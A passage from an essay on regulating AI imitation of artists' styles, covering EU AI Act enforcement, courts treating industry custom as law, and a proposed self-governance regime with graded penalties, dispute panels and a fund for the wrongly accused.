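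The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, so the threat is greater for small companies than for the largest.

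Models already on the European market by 2 August 2025 are exempt from the fines until August 2027. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns that it is unclear which date applies to newer models derived from older ones. Rights holders can still sue during the grace period.

A voluntary code of practice lets developers show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board approved it on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt, reduce the risk of infringing output, and give rights holders a contact for complaints. Most of these commitments are firm, but the duty to respect other opt-out signals depends on future standards or agreement, according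 to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. An artist who relies on a tag inside her pictures may therefore have less protection than one who controls her site's robots.txt.

Artists may have to wait for enforcement. Two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would probably begin with safety and security. An official described its approach to developers as "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The office has opened an online complaint tool, but developers' training summaries don't have to list every picture, so an artist may not be able to tell whether a developer used hers.

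Even strict enforcement of the code would not reach most style imitation. The code covers infringing output, and a picture in Rutkowski's style usually doesn't infringe. Its duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, which almost certainly excludes a hobbyist with 32 drawings. Hutiri and colleagues add that a developer can train a new model on the output of one that learned from an artist's work, after which nobody can trace the artist's contribution.

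The proposed check on each user's request would exclude an artist's work unless the artist had allowed that kind of use. An artist might permit fan art but not advertising. Lawmakers could make these conditions binding, but this would create a limited right in style and lead to disputes about whose style it is.

### When courts turn custom into law

Courts can turn voluntary rules into law without any legislation. Rothman (2007), in *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property*, describes a case about a sitcom that showed a poster of an artist's work in the background for less than thirty seconds. The trial court considered this fair use, but the appeals court disagreed, partly because television producers customarily paid for pictures on their sets.

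Custom and law can also reinforce each other. Publishers sued New York University over photocopied course readings, and after the settlement many universities and copy shops began paying for licences, although no court had ruled that they must. In 1991 a federal court ruled against the copy-shop chain Kinko's, in part because others in the industry were paying. Most of those that had not been paying then started, and appeals courts cited the common practice against those that still refused.

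The same could happen with style. If game studios began paying small fees for imitations to avoid bad publicity, a judge might later treat the fee as the normal price and unpaid imitation as a loss to the artist. Industry practice could affect false endorsement claims like the one against Midjourney even sooner, since they depend on what consumers believe. Rothman accepts that such practice is relevant to these claims. If companies normally used an artist's name only with permission, buyers would assume permission, and an honest "in the style of" label could become legally risky.

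Gatekeepers can also restrict lawful expression without a court's help. Don DeLillo wanted to call a novel *Panasonic*. His publisher asked the electronics company for permission and, when it refused, made him change the title, although Rothman thinks that nothing in trademark law should have stopped him.

Rothman would have courts consider how settled a custom is, why it arose, who took part in making it, whom it is being used against, what it is supposed to prove and what would follow from adopting it. Chefs' norms of credit do relatively well on this test because they try to balance protection with access, whereas many licensing customs exist only to avoid lawsuits. Documentary filmmakers' guidelines on fair use do badly because hardly any owners of the material filmmakers wanted to use helped write them. For the same reason, judges should give little weight to a code on AI and style that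 illustrators or developers wrote by themselves.

The law professor Richard Epstein accepted some of these points in a reply but defended custom as a guide in many disputes over contracts and accidents. The case for deferring to custom is weak in style imitation, because most of the people a custom would bind have no continuing relationship with the artists. Licences and codes should at least state that a payment is not evidence of a legal duty to pay. Judges could still treat it as evidence, but the statement would give them a reason not to assume that everyone who paid thought the law required it.

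### What a workable regime must contain

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how villagers share pastures, forests and irrigation water without ruining them. Long-lasting arrangements had features in common, including clear boundaries, a say for those whom the rules affect, accountable monitors, sanctions that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, and governments that let the groups organise. Imitation does not use up a style as sheep use up grass, though Geddes warns that a flood of copies can make distinctive features commonplace. But communities that share a resource and those that protect a style face much the same problem of keeping people willing to enforce the rules.

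Clear boundaries would mean a narrow rule, such as a ban on using a living artist's name, or a model trained mainly on her work, to make commercial imitations without her consent. It would affect model makers and buyers as well as artists. At least on the union side, the people covered by the Hollywood agreements supported them. Writers approved theirs with 90.38% of the vote, according to the WGA, and actors approved theirs with 91.4%, as Screen Daily (2026) reported. The Fashion Originators' Guild, by contrast, had to threaten more than half the shops that cooperated with it.

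Freelancers would also need permission to organise. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2022 that let some self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively without breaking competition law. American illustrators would probably need a new exemption before they could jointly refuse to supply a studio that bought imitations.

Ostrom found that first penalties were often surprisingly light. In some Japanese villages, guards could accept cash and sake as settlement from anyone they caught breaking the rules of the common forest. Light penalties leave room for honest mistakes, and people are more willing to report a neighbour if the penalty will not ruin them. Oliar and Sprigman found that penalties among comedians also start light and become heavier.

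However, light penalties also make cheating more profitable. Suppose a seller earns $500 from each imitation and has a 30% chance of getting caught each time. On average, he makes 2.3 sales, worth about $1,170, before he is first caught. If the only penalty for a first offence is to hand over the money from that sale, he keeps the $1,170. But suppose a second offence also brings a three-month suspension from a platform where he earns $1,000 a month. If he continues until then, he would keep an average of about $2,330 from undetected sales but lose $3,000 from the suspension, leaving him worse off overall.

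Someone selling AI imitations of an artist's style can still profit by stopping after the first offence. The regime could reduce this advantage by making first offenders disclose their earlier sales and pay the artist her share. It could then suspend repeat offenders and exclude only those who ignore earlier decisions. Exclusion should end after a fixed time, because people who can never return have little reason to follow the rules.

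Settling a dispute must be cheap enough to be worthwhile over a $500 commission. An artist would first write privately to the person they accuse, as comedians do, and many cases would end there. A small panel could decide the rest within a month, about as long as SAG-AFTRA expects its own procedure to take. One member should know the kind of art involved without competing with either side, and another should come from outside the profession. The accuser would have to supply the evidence. The accused could answer with sketches, layered files or a list of training images, but should not have to draw for hours in front of a hostile audience.

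Unlike in a duidu, either side should be able to appeal once to different people, with the heavier penalties on hold until the appeal is decided. The panel's members would need to receive fixed pay, publish the reasons for their decisions and take no share of any award.

When the panel clears someone, the platform should restore their account and certification, and announce the result wherever it announced the accusation. An accuser who lied should pay the costs. Charging accusers for reasonable mistakes would stop people from reporting real breaches, so the regime also needs a fund to compensate the wrongly accused. If 1,000 members each paid $50 a year and the panel heard 20 cases at $500 each, $40,000 would remain, enough to give ten wrongly accused people $4,000 each.

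No fund of that size could have replaced the $2 million book deal that Jerry Falade lost amid rumours of AI use. Protection against losses like that is only useful before the panel reaches its decision. The panel would have to keep accusations confidential until then, and publishers would have to agree not to cancel a contract before it decides.
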